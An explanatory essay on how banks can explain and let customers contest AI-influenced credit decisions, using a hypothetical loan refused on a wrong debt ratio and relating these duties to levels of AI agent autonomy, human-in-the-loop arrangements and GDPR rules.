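# Explaining and contesting AI-influenced decisions about customers, and how these duties limit AI autonomy

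## What it means to explain and to contest an AI-influenced decision

Banks, insurers and payment firms use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whom to lend to, what to charge and which accounts to freeze. An AI-influenced decision is a decision about a person that an AI system makes, recommends or materially shapes. It is significant if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on that person, as a refusal of credit does. Both law and ethics demand that the customer should be able to learn the reasons for such a decision (explainability) and dispute the result before someone who can change it (contestability). These demands affect how much of the work a firm can leave to a machine.

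In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to her bank for a loan of €8,000. The bank uses a scoring model, which turns facts about an applicant into points, and she gets 484. The pass mark is 500, so the bank refuses. Part of the shortfall comes from her debt ratio, the share of her monthly income that goes on repaying debt. The bank's file puts it at 30%, but the correct figure is 22%, because she paid off one of the listed loans some time ago and nobody removed it. She has an obvious interest in finding out whether the correct figure would earn her the missing 16 points, which depends on how the scorecard weighs the ratio.

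### Explaining the model, explaining the decision, justifying the decision

Suppose she asks the bank why it refused. The bank could answer by describing its model: applicants gain points for income and for years in the same job, they lose points as their debt ratio rises, and the bank turns down anyone under 500. This is a global explanation, which is the same for every applicant. She would learn from it that the debt ratio counts, but not that the bank has hers wrong. A local explanation concerns one decision. The bank would tell her that she scored 484 and that a debt ratio of 30% accounted for much of the 16 points she lacked, so she could see that it had used a false figure.

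Legal texts often blur this difference. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a paper on the regulation of AI in the public sector, notes that many policy documents provide for explainability without settling whether the explanation should be global or local, or whether it should come before or after the decision. The paper's own definition, information about a system's "logic, core parameters, and specific purposes", is closer to a global explanation, and a bank could meet it without the applicant learning that the old loan was still on her file. For a customer, explainability has to meet a stricter definition, the ability to give her the reasons that actually produced the decision, in a form she can use. A plausible reason that someone at the bank composed afterwards doesn't meet this definition because it didn't produce the decision, and a printout of every weight in the model probably doesn't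 either, because she couldn't use it.

A counterfactual explanation, a common type of local explanation, states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give the example of a loan that the lender would have approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. To produce such an explanation, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would flip the outcome. This takes little effort because nobody has to examine the model's internal workings. However, it requires a way to measure the size of a change, and Huang and Grote concede that people can dispute whether a sensible measure exists.

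Neither a global nor a local explanation shows that the refusal was right. The bank can accurately report that it based its refusal partly on a ratio of 30%, even though that figure is false. To justify the decision, the bank would also have to defend its reasons, which includes showing that they are true.

Huang and Grote use "justification" to mean the defence of using the model at all, on the whole population of applicants. Part of that defence concerns reliability, which developers establish from the model's track record on test data. The other part is moral, and includes whether the model treats groups fairly and whether the institution is using its power legitimately. Experts produce this kind of justification, and ordinary customers can at most expect an assurance that it exists. Huang and Grote also report Dishaw's opposing view that a justification must convey the reasons for the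 particular decision. The loan case suggests keeping both senses, because a model that judges 95 applicants in 100 correctly may well be a good model to use, but its overall accuracy does not answer an objection from one of the five it misjudged.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) defines precisely how a bank's decision can be wrong by the bank's own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Let y = 1 for an applicant who would repay and y = 0 for one who would not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y. The bank cannot observe y in advance, so it relies on features x, such as salary and existing debt, and sets a threshold τ that reflects how much risk it accepts. A decision is *epistemically correct* if the bank approves exactly when p(x), the true probability of repayment given those features,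 is above τ. In practice, the bank does not know p(x) either, and its record of the features may contain mistakes. It therefore approves when p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is a model's estimate of the probability and x̃ is the features on file.

In the example, τ is the pass mark of 500, the 30% belongs to x̃ and the 22% belongs to x. The applicant can therefore accept the bank's appetite for risk and its principle of lending only to people likely to repay, and still challenge the refusal by arguing that the bank has not applied its own policy to her. Freiesleben and colleagues count an incorrect feature value as a ground for reversal if correcting it would change the outcome. A decision can also be normatively correct but epistemically wrong. If she would have lost her job next year and defaulted, the refusal was normatively correct by luck, though it may still have been epistemically wrong given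 everything the bank could have known.

An applicant could also object to the policy itself by arguing that a pass mark of 500 is too harsh for everyone. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside. They are legitimate, but to win one, a customer has to persuade the bank to change its values, which is much harder than sending in proof that a loan is closed.

### What contesting takes

Contestability is the affected person's ability to dispute a decision before someone who can change it. Writers disagree about how much the concept covers. Huang and Grote require only that the person receive enough information to have a basis for demanding that the firm revoke the decision. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025) reviewed the existing definitions in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* and arrived at a much wider one, which also includes influence over a system's future decisions.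 The narrow definition suits Huang and Grote's question of what explanations can do for people, but it doesn't require the firm to provide anyone to hear the dispute, and without such a person even someone with perfect evidence cannot contest a decision.

When a single customer contests a single refusal, the process has five parts. The first is notice that the bank has decided, that an AI system had a part in the decision, and that she may object. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for clear rules on who is eligible, a plain-language notice of rights and an easy way to file. Moreira and colleagues report from the literature that people often get too little notice and cannot tell where to send an appeal. The second part is usable reasons, and here contestability depends on explainability. The third part is a chance to add facts or argument. The European Union's General Data Protection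 Regulation (GDPR) includes a right for the person to "express his or her point of view" on certain automated decisions. In this case the fact is a closing statement for the old loan. An argument might be that the bank can learn little from the debt ratio of someone whose pay is about to rise.

The bank must provide the remaining parts. The first is a reviewer with the authority to change the result, which a call-centre employee who can only read 484 off a screen does not have. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that the reconsideration should be impartial and follow a defined timetable. The second is a remedy. *Two Means to an End Goal* lists control over input data and requests to revise a decision as separate ways of challenging a system, and the applicant needs both. She needs the refusal reversed to get the loan, and her file corrected so that the same dead debt doesn't count against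 her next time.

If only the reasons were missing, she would still know about the refusal and where to write, and an attentive officer with full powers would still read her letter. She would probably send recent payslips, a reference from her employer and a paragraph about never having missed a payment. All of it might be true, but none of it would address the repaid loan, because she wouldn't know that the loan was the problem. The officer might find the error by chance, but nothing in her letter would point to it.

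A borrower might instead be given reasons but no reviewer to appeal to. The bank writes that a debt ratio of 30% counted heavily against her. She sees that the figure is wrong, but the letter only invites her to apply again in six months. Moreira and colleagues describe contesting without explanation as arbitrary, and explanation without contesting as passive information. Their scale for rating systems gives up to two points each for explainability and openness to contestation, so a fully transparent model that nobody may challenge scores two for the first and zero for the second. They allow that some contesting is possible without full explanations, for example from patterns across many outcomes. A consumer group might assemble such patterns, but a single borrower has only her own outcome.

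The invitation to reapply is a form of what the literature calls recourse, which is advice on how to get a better decision in future. Huang and Grote distinguish this from contesting, which aims to change a past decision. Freiesleben and colleagues add that a person who seeks recourse accepts the refusal as correct and tries to change her circumstances, whereas a person who contests it maintains that it was wrong. "With a lower debt ratio you would have passed" is useful advice to someone whose ratio really is 30%, but for this applicant it is evidence of a mistake. A bank that offers it only as advice is in effect telling her to pay off a loan she has already paid off. Huang and Grote also observe that developers and firms have to show that a model is reliable in general, while the customer has to find the error in her own case.

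### Decisions a system makes, recommends or informs

The bank could divide the work between software and staff in several ways. If a program only gathers the applicant's income and debts onto one page, and a loan officer reads the page and makes the decision, the system informs the decision. If the program also adds the word "decline" and the officer confirms it or departs from it, the system recommends. If the refusal goes out without any employee looking at the application, the system decides. The false ratio does damage in all three cases. It may be hardest to catch when the system only informs, because the officer sees the 30% as a fact about the applicant and has little reason to treat it as a machine's output.

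*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) separates these cases by who holds the authority to decide. On this account, many systems that firms describe as having a human in the loop really have an AI in the loop, because a person remains the main decision-maker and the software supplies analysis or suggestions. One would judge software that assists a person by whether the person decides better with it, and software that decides by whether its own decisions are accurate. As systems gain the ability to carry out actions, authority starts to move towards them.

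A recommendation can become a decision in practice. Formally, a score of 484 is only something the officer may consider, but if she declines everyone below 500, the score determines the outcome. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of how people take part in running AI systems, cites the *SCHUFA* case, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. A separate test determines how much an officer must do for her involvement to count in law.

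### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded the independence of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment to today's levels of driving automation. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels for AI agents, which are software that plans and takes actions with tools such as a web browser or a database. They named each level after the role left to the user, and defined autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Mills (2026) adopted their scale in *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. The lending cases in the table are invented.

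| Level | Human's role | Control the human keeps | The €8,000 application |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Runs the whole workflow; the agent acts only on request or with approval | A loan officer assesses the application and asks the system to add up the debts on file |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work; can edit the agent's output or take over | The system works out the debt ratio while the officer checks the applicant's employment; she can overwrite its figure |
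| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences; may have no direct way to edit or take over | The system runs the assessment and asks the officer whether to treat a yearly bonus as regular income |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and clears obstacles | The system settles on a refusal and waits for the officer to approve it |
| 5 | Observer | Can read a log and use an emergency off-switch | The system refuses and sends the letter; staff can see the case in the log |

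The human in every row works for the bank. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever requests the agent's services, which for a scoring system is the lender. The applicant has no place on the scale, so she can't tell from the level alone whether she will get reasons or a reviewer. In Mills's examples, the human is more naturally the customer. An agent uses her input to compare savings products, or prepares a transfer and waits for approval. When somebody describes a financial system as working at Level 4, it is therefore worth asking whether the bank or the customer approves its actions.

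The labels can also mislead. The common arrangement in which a system recommends and an officer confirms each case fits Level 4 as Feng and colleagues describe it, because the officer can do little more than approve or reject. However, Mills's executive summary says that at the consultant level the AI recommends and the human decides, which would put the same arrangement at Level 3. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale on which the *AI* is a consultant at Level 2 and a collaborator at Level 3, reversing the order of the two titles. Describing what the officer can do is safer than relying on the level number.

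An agent's level of autonomy is a design choice and does not measure its capability. Feng and colleagues illustrate this by describing the same agent, with the same model, tools and surroundings, at each of the five levels. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run alone on a narrow task. In lending, a bank could let a simple scorecard that only adds points refuse applicants at Level 5, and could confine the most powerful language model on the market to Level 1, where it summarises payslips on request.

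Some researchers separate autonomy from capability less clearly. Morris and colleagues, whose work *Defining AI Agents* discusses, suggest that higher levels of autonomy become attainable as AI grows more capable. This is partly right, since a bank would be foolish to give a job to a system that cannot do it. But capability only limits what a bank could sensibly delegate. It does not settle what the bank does delegate or what the law should let it delegate. Feng and colleagues do not fully separate the two either. To measure an agent's level, they propose to start it on a task alone, add human help step by step until it reaches a set success rate, and name the level after the least help that sufficed. That looks rather like a test of capability. Their proposal for autonomy certificates fits their definition better, because it treats the level as something people choose. An outside body would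 set the highest level at which an agent may run, given its tools and its setting.

Mills reports that more than half of financial industry respondents are piloting or deploying agents, mostly in limited roles and under human oversight.

### In, on and out of the loop

The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are older and looser than the five levels but still widely used. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue of checks from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, defines all three. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete any task unless a person operates it or confirms the step. With a human on the loop, the system normally works by itself while people supervise and can correct or override its decisions afterwards. With the human out of the loop, people decide only whether to use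 the system and perhaps how to set it up. The catalogue classes automated credit decisions as "on the loop", unless nobody can override them afterwards, in which case they count as "out of the loop".

The five levels only partly match the distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop. Levels 1 and 2 put a human in the loop. Level 3 does so only if the human must be consulted before the decision takes effect. Level 4 depends on which actions need approval, so a bank that requires a signature for large loans but not for small ones has a human in the loop for only some customers. At Level 5, the human could be either on or out of the loop. Feng and colleagues give the Level 5 observer only a switch that stops the whole system, which would not help reverse one woman's refusal.

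*Constitutive vs. Corrective* replaces these descriptions with a causal test. A person on the loop has a corrective role: the process would ordinarily produce its decision without her, but she could step in to prevent, change or override it. A person in the loop has a constitutive role, because the decision does not come about without her. The causal test and the Fraunhofer catalogue seem to differ on appeals. The catalogue's wording covers correction after the event, so a bank that refuses applications automatically and reopens cases when customers complain would have people on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* lists several points at which a person can intervene, but an intervention that targets the output itself comes before the output takes effect. A review that starts after the refusal letter has arrived would then not count as having a person on the loop.

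*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* uses "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people intervene selectively, which is close to what the catalogue means by "on the loop". "Human in the loop" is most useful as a term for systems in which a person must act before a decision takes effect, because that is what matters to the customer. Human review means that a person reconsiders the decision after the customer has objected. A bank can have either without the other. It might require an officer to approve every refusal but offer no appeal, or it might run its lending at Level 5 and keep a well-staffed appeals desk.

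## Why customers are owed reasons and a way to object

Explanations and appeals cost a bank money, partly for staff whom the scoring model was supposed to replace, so the bank can fairly ask why it owes customers either one. Writers have given five main reasons: the customer's dignity, her agency, errors in her file, the bank's power over her, and the value of being heard. These reasons support different duties, and only some give her a claim to have a person involved.

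### Dignity

The argument from dignity is that a machine alone should not decide a person's case, because everyone must be treated as an individual and a scoring system treats her as a bundle of traits she shares with others. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examines this argument and several others, mainly as they apply to state decisions. He links the duty to treat people as individuals to Kant's principle that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. He also cites Germany's Constitutional Court, which relied on human dignity in 2006 to strike down a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked aircraft.

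The second premise is harder to defend, because loan officers generalise too. An officer who worries about an applicant with three jobs in two years is worried because other people with that history have missed payments. Huq points out that even good judgement often depends on generalisations, and that a machine can receive evidence about the individual while a human relies on statistics. He also asks why population-wide evidence should be good enough for seat-belt laws but not for predictions about one person. That comparison is less convincing, because a loan refusal singles someone out in a way that a seat-belt law doesn't.

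The argument also depends on people showing the applicant more respect than a machine would. Huq doubts that they do, because an official may rush through her case or dislike her, and she may have to discuss her failings with a powerful stranger. He mentions a therapy chatbot that users find easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Somebody who once defaulted on a credit card might well prefer an online form to an interview at the branch.

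A narrower version of the argument still holds despite these points. The applicant with 484 points has little reason to feel insulted that a program worked out her debt ratio. She has much more reason if she has no way to get the bank to consider that one of her loans is closed, because then nothing she knows can affect how the bank treats her. She could make the same complaint about a human officer who never opened her letters.

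### Agency

Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from what people need to look after their own interests. She adopts a view on which a right limits decision-makers' discretion and has to pass three tests. It must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject.

The interest Vredenburgh has in mind is *informed self-advocacy*, which consists of three abilities. People need to be able to represent their interests and values to those who make the rules. They need to know the rules well enough to plan around them, for example by paying down a debt before applying for a mortgage. They also need to be able to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning depends on accountability, since there is little point in spending two years improving a credit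 record if a clerical error can undo the work and nobody will fix it. Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid, but these include private firms that distribute goods that matter for justice, and credit is one of her examples.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need reasons for a decision, as well as some evidence that a firm has treated them badly. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might be discriminatory and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and could learn that they had scored "red" without realising that there was anything to object to, because they wouldn't know why the employer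 thought the test relevant.

Cost is the most difficult of the three tests. A simple explanation may leave out what the customer needs, a detailed one may be useful only to experts, and tailoring one to each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give a high-level description of their rules and the main reasons for them, and that people get free expert help in using it. She cites an Australian welfare system that assumed people earned their yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts, and so sent mistaken debt notices to many seasonal workers. Once public campaigns had explained the method, recipients could correct the mistakes without knowing in detail how the system had produced their own notices.

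The Australian system applied a flawed method to everyone, so a global explanation was enough to expose the flaw. The loan applicant needs a local explanation because the problem is one entry in one file. Vredenburgh partly allows for this, accepting that loan applicants need more personal explanations in societies where credit does more to determine people's prospects. She also notes that US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal.

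*No right to an explanation*, by contrast, argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. The dispute is about moral rights, however, and a legislature could have good reasons to create a legal right where no moral one existed before.

### Error

A simpler argument for giving reasons is that it helps firms find errors. Files contain mistakes, and the people they describe often know the facts that would expose them, so a firm that gives its reasons will hear about mistakes it would otherwise miss. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error emerged only because one person looked into the result.

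Lenders particularly need such objections. A bank that approves someone who cannot repay learns of its mistake when she misses payments, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, it usually never finds out, because it never lends her the money. A customer who objects is one of the few people who can tell the bank about a wrongful refusal.

An objection helps only if the fact the customer raises bears on the decision and the bank can check it, as it can with a closing statement from the other lender. If hearing objections introduces more errors overall than it removes, accuracy becomes a reason against hearing them.

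### Power

The bank writes the rule and holds the data, while the applicant may know nothing about either. Vredenburgh argues that this mix of unequal authority and scattered knowledge lets decision-makers act for bad reasons, and that explanations help people protect themselves. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* reports a related view from the philosopher Seth Lazar. He thinks that anyone who deploys systems that determine what people may know or have owes those people enough reasons to judge whether that power over them is legitimate.

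A single bank among fifty has little power of this kind. Vredenburgh thinks personal explanations are less important where banks use several different scoring models. But if every lender buys the same score, a person refused by one has nowhere else to go.

Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compare users of AI systems with the owner of a faulty radio, who could complain to the manufacturer and get a replacement. They argue that AI users generally have no similar way to get redress and that the law should give them one. A borrower who is refused a loan is in a weaker position than the radio's owner, because she has bought nothing and the bank loses little if she leaves angry.

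Huq shares the worry about power but doubts that individual rights would solve the problem. Scattered customers would have to use their rights in ways that added up to collective pressure, and experience with rights over personal data online makes him pessimistic about that. His doubt is a good reason to let regulators and consumer groups also see how a firm decides, but a weaker reason to withhold the explanation from the applicant, who may only want the €8,000 she applied for.

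### Being heard

Tom Tyler has studied why people defer to the police and the courts. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, his research on procedural justice shows that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavourable ones, when the authorities give understandable explanations that signal neutrality, respect and a chance to speak. Huq cites the same research but adds that in 2017 Nagin and Telep challenged the evidence that procedural justice affects compliance with the law.

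Tyler's finding, if correct, gives a bank a self-interested reason to listen to customers, but it doesn't show that the bank owes them a hearing. People may accept a bad decision because someone listened to them politely, so a bank that wanted only acceptance could train its staff to listen sympathetically and change nothing. To show that customers are owed a hearing, one must add either that what they say might change the decision or that taking part has value even if the decision stays the same.

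Huq considers the second possibility and quotes the view that people who lose the chance to justify their actions lose some of their self-worth. He replies that wanting to deal with a human may be a habit of the present generation, and that our children may find automated decisions ordinary. He may be right about how people will feel in the future, but that doesn't help a customer who feels ignored now.

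### How privacy law came to regulate decisions

None of these arguments is about personal data, yet Europe's main rule on automated decisions is part of data protection law. This is because organisations gain power over people by keeping files on them, and most of the harm occurs when someone acts on a file. A right to see and correct the file helps with false entries, such as the repaid loan, but it helps less with profiling, which the GDPR defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate people, for example by predicting their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. An applicant who can prove that her ratio is 22% still cannot disprove a predicted 12% chance that she will default. To protect her from a bad profile, legislators therefore had to regulate how the bank uses it.

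France was early to restrict automated decisions. Article 2 of its 1978 law on information technology, data files and civil liberties barred courts from basing a decision on automatic processing that described a person's profile or personality, if the decision involved assessing human conduct. A second clause dealt with the same kind of decision by administrative bodies. Huq found no sign that anyone ever applied the article to machine learning, which hardly anyone used at the time.

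The European Union followed in 1995 with Article 15 of its Data Protection Directive. It required member states to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects on them or significantly affected them, if those decisions rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects of them. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) describes this as a qualified right. Italy, for example, banned purely automated decisions in judicial proceedings but gave people only a right to object to those made by private firms.

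Article 15 seems to have changed little in practice. Huq knew of only one court decision on it, a German ruling that credit scoring fell outside its scope. The EU's Court of Justice took a very different view of scoring under the GDPR in *SCHUFA*.

The motives behind the directive are also hard to establish. Bygrave thought that legislators feared automation would reduce people's role in shaping important decisions. Huq calls this a tautology, because it doesn't explain why a machine's decision is worse than a person's. That criticism is fair if "people" means only officials, but if the word includes the people the decisions affect, Bygrave's explanation comes close to the argument from agency.

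Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, treats dignity as central to the history of these rules. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, likewise see the GDPR's framework as an attempt to put human beings and their dignity above technology and economic efficiency.

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and its Article 22 replaced Article 15. The reasoning is clearer in Recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding. One example it gives of a covered decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under the recital, people should get specific information, human intervention, a chance to express their point of view, an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. Firms should also use appropriate statistical procedures and correct inaccuracies in the data. This list reflects most of the five arguments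 to some extent. However, the explanation appears only in the recital, not among the safeguards in Article 22, and scholars have disputed ever since whether the GDPR gives people a right to one.

Because the rule is based on data protection, it doesn't apply to a loan officer who refuses someone on a hunch, since she has not made an automated decision. Her customer may know just as little about the reasons as one refused by a machine. Vredenburgh insists that her argument covers bureaucracies of every kind. She opens with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which human officials arrest and execute a man without ever telling him the charge.

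### Would a better machine protect people better?

If a bank takes a decision away from a machine, it usually gives it to a person, and people are often opaque, inconsistent and biased. Huq bases his objection on this comparison, arguing that machine-learning systems are roughly as opaque as human minds, so opacity is no reason to prefer the human. Where the task is to predict something and there is plenty of past data, he expects the machine to make fewer wrongful refusals and fewer wrongful approvals. One study he cites, of arraignments in domestic violence cases, estimated that a model could cut repeat offending among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

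Adding a human to check the machine may make decisions worse. In 2005, the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites research finding that probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode risk scores.

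Huq rejects a more modest design in which the bank lets only applicants refused by a narrow margin, such as one 16 points short, appeal to a human. This is partly because he expects wealth, education and social class to determine who appeals. Deserving applicants like Catherine Taylor would appeal, but so would undeserving ones, whom he calls Elizabeth Taylors, and a reviewer could not easily tell them apart. Psyche's essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved. If these parents often succeed, appeals increase the number of errors.

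He also argues that if the rule allows only a fixed list of facts, anything else the applicant tells a reviewer is irrelevant. And if the model ignores something that matters, he thinks the institution should add it for everyone, since fixing one case at a time may delay the general fix. Insisting on human judgement can also make results worse. In 2018, the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program for locating defective water pipes, and the city found far fewer once people chose where to look.

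Huq tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. The system would have to avoid flawed training data and meet common industry standards of performance, and auditors could test it as a whole. The loan applicant could then demand a sound model, but not that a person reconsider her refusal. Huq says explicitly that an error in one case does not by itself establish a wrong. He observes that criminal courts, by convicting on proof beyond reasonable doubt, accept that some convictions will be mistaken.

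### Replies to Huq

The comparison with criminal courts also supports giving customers reasons and a way to object. Courts tolerate some mistaken convictions, but they let the accused see the charge, produce evidence and appeal. The errors they accept are those that remain after people have had a fair chance to correct them. The loan applicant is asking for the same chance, and a bank can give it to her without promising never to make a mistake.

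Huq's evidence on overrides also weakens the case for appeals less than it seems to. It concerns probation officers who replaced a model's estimate of risk with their own, and judges who gained more discretion over punishment. An employee who reads a closing statement and changes 30% to 22% only corrects an input, and the model can then produce the new score. The evidence is a serious reason not to let a reviewer approve a loan because the applicant seems honest, but it has little bearing on proof that a record is false. Such proof also helps with the Elizabeth Taylors, because they would have to forge it.

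Huq deliberately limits his analysis to the state. A private lender is different because it wants a model that makes money across all its customers, and such a model may wrongly refuse a small group whose custom is worth little. Auditors of the whole system could find that pattern if they looked for it, but they would be unlikely to find one repaid loan in one woman's file. The next version of the model might also arrive long after she needed the money.

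Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the idea that replacing human judgement with machines is an improvement because human judgement is flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be. They also argue that automation favours whatever firms can count, which changes the nature of the decision. Huq agrees that machines should not make ethical judgements, so the disagreement is about which decisions are ethical judgements. Estimating the chance of repayment looks like a prediction, but deciding whether to freeze the account of a man who says his brother is in danger and needs the money tonight looks much less like one. Solove and Matsumi also concede that people often review algorithms' output badly, which makes a human check a doubtful remedy even for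 moral decisions.

Another reply accepts that the machine may be more accurate. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* argues that people judge power by whether those who hold it are entitled to it and answer for it, and that good performance does not settle this. This is a good argument against a firm that answers every complaint by citing its accuracy rate. But it doesn't show that a human must give the answer, and customers might reasonably accept a less personal process if it were right much more often.

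### Which arguments require a human

A program could do much of what the argument from error requires. It could accept the closing statement, confirm it with the other lender, change the ratio and score the application again within minutes. A person is needed when the model has no input for the customer's fact, such as an upcoming raise when the form covers only past income. The bank could add a field for expected income, but somebody would first have to notice that it was missing.

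On the argument from agency, customers are owed reasons and an appeal that works. Vredenburgh allows that AI systems could sometimes serve as the free experts who explain decisions, with human help reserved for people who have to navigate an appeal. On the argument from power, customers are owed a check by someone the bank does not control, and an extra signature from a bank employee does little to provide one. The argument from procedural justice does not settle whether a human is needed, because that depends on whether customers can feel heard by a program, which experiments would have to test.

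Only the strong version of the dignity argument, that a person should be judged by another person, requires a human in every significant decision. Someone who accepts it will oppose Level 5 lending no matter how accurate the model or how good the appeals desk is. People who care mainly about agency or error can accept Level 5 if customers get usable reasons and quick corrections. Huq's argument would support Level 5 for a well-tested model even without individual human review.

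The last two camps can still have reason to want a person involved earlier, because a late correction doesn't always undo the harm. A bank can often grant a wrongly refused loan a week late with little harm. But if it wrongly freezes the account a customer pays her rent from, correcting the mistake a week later may not save her tenancy.

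## How the level of autonomy limits explanation and challenge

A loan officer who works through an application knows the reasons for her decision and can look at it again if the applicant phones with a correction. The more of this work a bank hands to an AI system, the more it needs another way to explain decisions to customers and hear their challenges. Explainability and contestability can therefore be requirements that a firm must meet before it may run a system at a given level of autonomy.

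### The argument for a gate

The argument runs in four steps:

1. A firm that makes a significant decision about a customer owes her reasons she can use and a challenge that can change the result.
2. To give such reasons, the firm needs a record of what drove the result. To hear a challenge, it needs a person with the authority to change the result, and enough time before the harm occurs.
3. When employees do the work, they supply much of this in passing. The more a system does alone, the less they supply, and the more the firm has to build separately.
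4. The firm may therefore run the system only up to the highest level at which it still supplies the record, the reviewer and the time.

For the woman who scored 484, the record would have to show the 30% debt ratio the bank used and the loans it counted. The reviewer would need the power to correct the ratio and reverse the refusal. How quickly the review must finish depends on why she wants the money. If she has to replace the car she drives to work, a reversal after two months comes too late, because by then she will have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate or lost her job.

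The resulting limit on autonomy applies to one kind of decision at one firm, and the firm can raise it. A bank that stores detailed logs, staffs an appeals desk and waits a week before sending refusal letters may be able to justify a higher level of autonomy than a bank that keeps only a basic log.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that more autonomy means less explanation. An officer may write only "affordability" in the file, whereas a scorecard can store every point it adds or subtracts. The records from a scorecard at Level 5 may well explain refusals better than those from an officer at Level 1. The gate is still justified as long as nobody treats the level as a measure of how good the reasons are. The bank has to show that it can produce the record, and the level indicates only how far it can rely on its staff to produce it in their normal work.

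For the same reason, a bank should check the gate when it changes the model as well as when it raises the level of autonomy. Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, and observes that adding AI to a loan assessment that already runs automatically does not change the role of staff. But the customer may still be worse off if the bank replaces a scorecard with a model whose workings nobody can follow, because the reasons for a decision become harder to give even though the level of autonomy stays the same.

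Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, puts the part of the argument that concerns records into a formula. Let A be the authority that an institution delegates in a decision, ρ(A) the verification which that authority demands, and V the verification which the retained evidence makes possible. The shortfall, which Han calls the Verifiability Gap, is

G = max(0, ρ(A) − V).

An institution can defend its delegation only where G = 0, so its evidence sets an "authority ceiling". Suppose, in invented units, that recommending a loan decision requires 5 units of evidence and refusing a loan without human approval requires 8. A bank whose records provide 6 units may let its system recommend decisions but not refuse loans on its own, however accurate the system is. Han shows how one could in principle measure evidence in bits of information, but a bank would find it hard to do so for its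 own lending. The formula also leaves out the reviewer and the time.

### One loan at five levels

The table follows the €8,000 application through the five levels. The false debt ratio is on file in every case.

| Level and human role | Who can give the reasons | What record exists | When someone can catch the false ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The officer, who made the decision | Her notes and the total she asked the system to add up | While she reads the file |
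| 2, collaborator | The officer, at least for the parts she did or checked | The system's figures and her changes to them | When she checks the ratio, which she can overwrite |
| 3, consultant | The officer for the advice she gave; for the rest, someone who reads the log | The system's questions, her answers and whatever the log stores | During the assessment, if a question leads her to the debts |
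| 4, approver | The officer for why she signed; the log for why the system proposed a refusal | The proposal, the data behind it and her approval | Before the letter goes out, if she looks behind the proposal |
| 5, observer | Nobody from memory; an employee has to read the log | Only what the bank designed the system to save | After the letter, usually because the applicant objects |

Level 3 may be worse for the applicant than its name suggests. The system asks the officer whether to count a yearly bonus as regular income, and she gives a sensible answer, but she never sees the list of debts. If the applicant phones her, she can explain her answer about the bonus, but that had nothing to do with the error.

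At Level 4, the system and the officer can have different reasons for the same refusal. The system may have proposed it because of the debt ratio, while the officer signed because she was worried about a gap in the applicant's employment. A letter that mentions only the ratio would then be incomplete. The applicant could prove that the loan is closed and still face an objection nobody had told her about. The bank can avoid this by asking the officer to record her own reason whenever it differs from the system's.

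At Level 5, the applicant's ability to understand and challenge a refusal depends largely on what the log records. An entry that reads "484, refused" is useless to her. A better entry would include the ratio, the debts used to calculate it with the source and date of each, the points each factor contributed and the scorecard version. With that entry, a new employee could explain the refusal in a few minutes, and the applicant would spot the repaid loan when he read out the debts. But even the best log would help her only after the refusal, unless the bank gave her an earlier chance to object.

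### Accountability at the observer end

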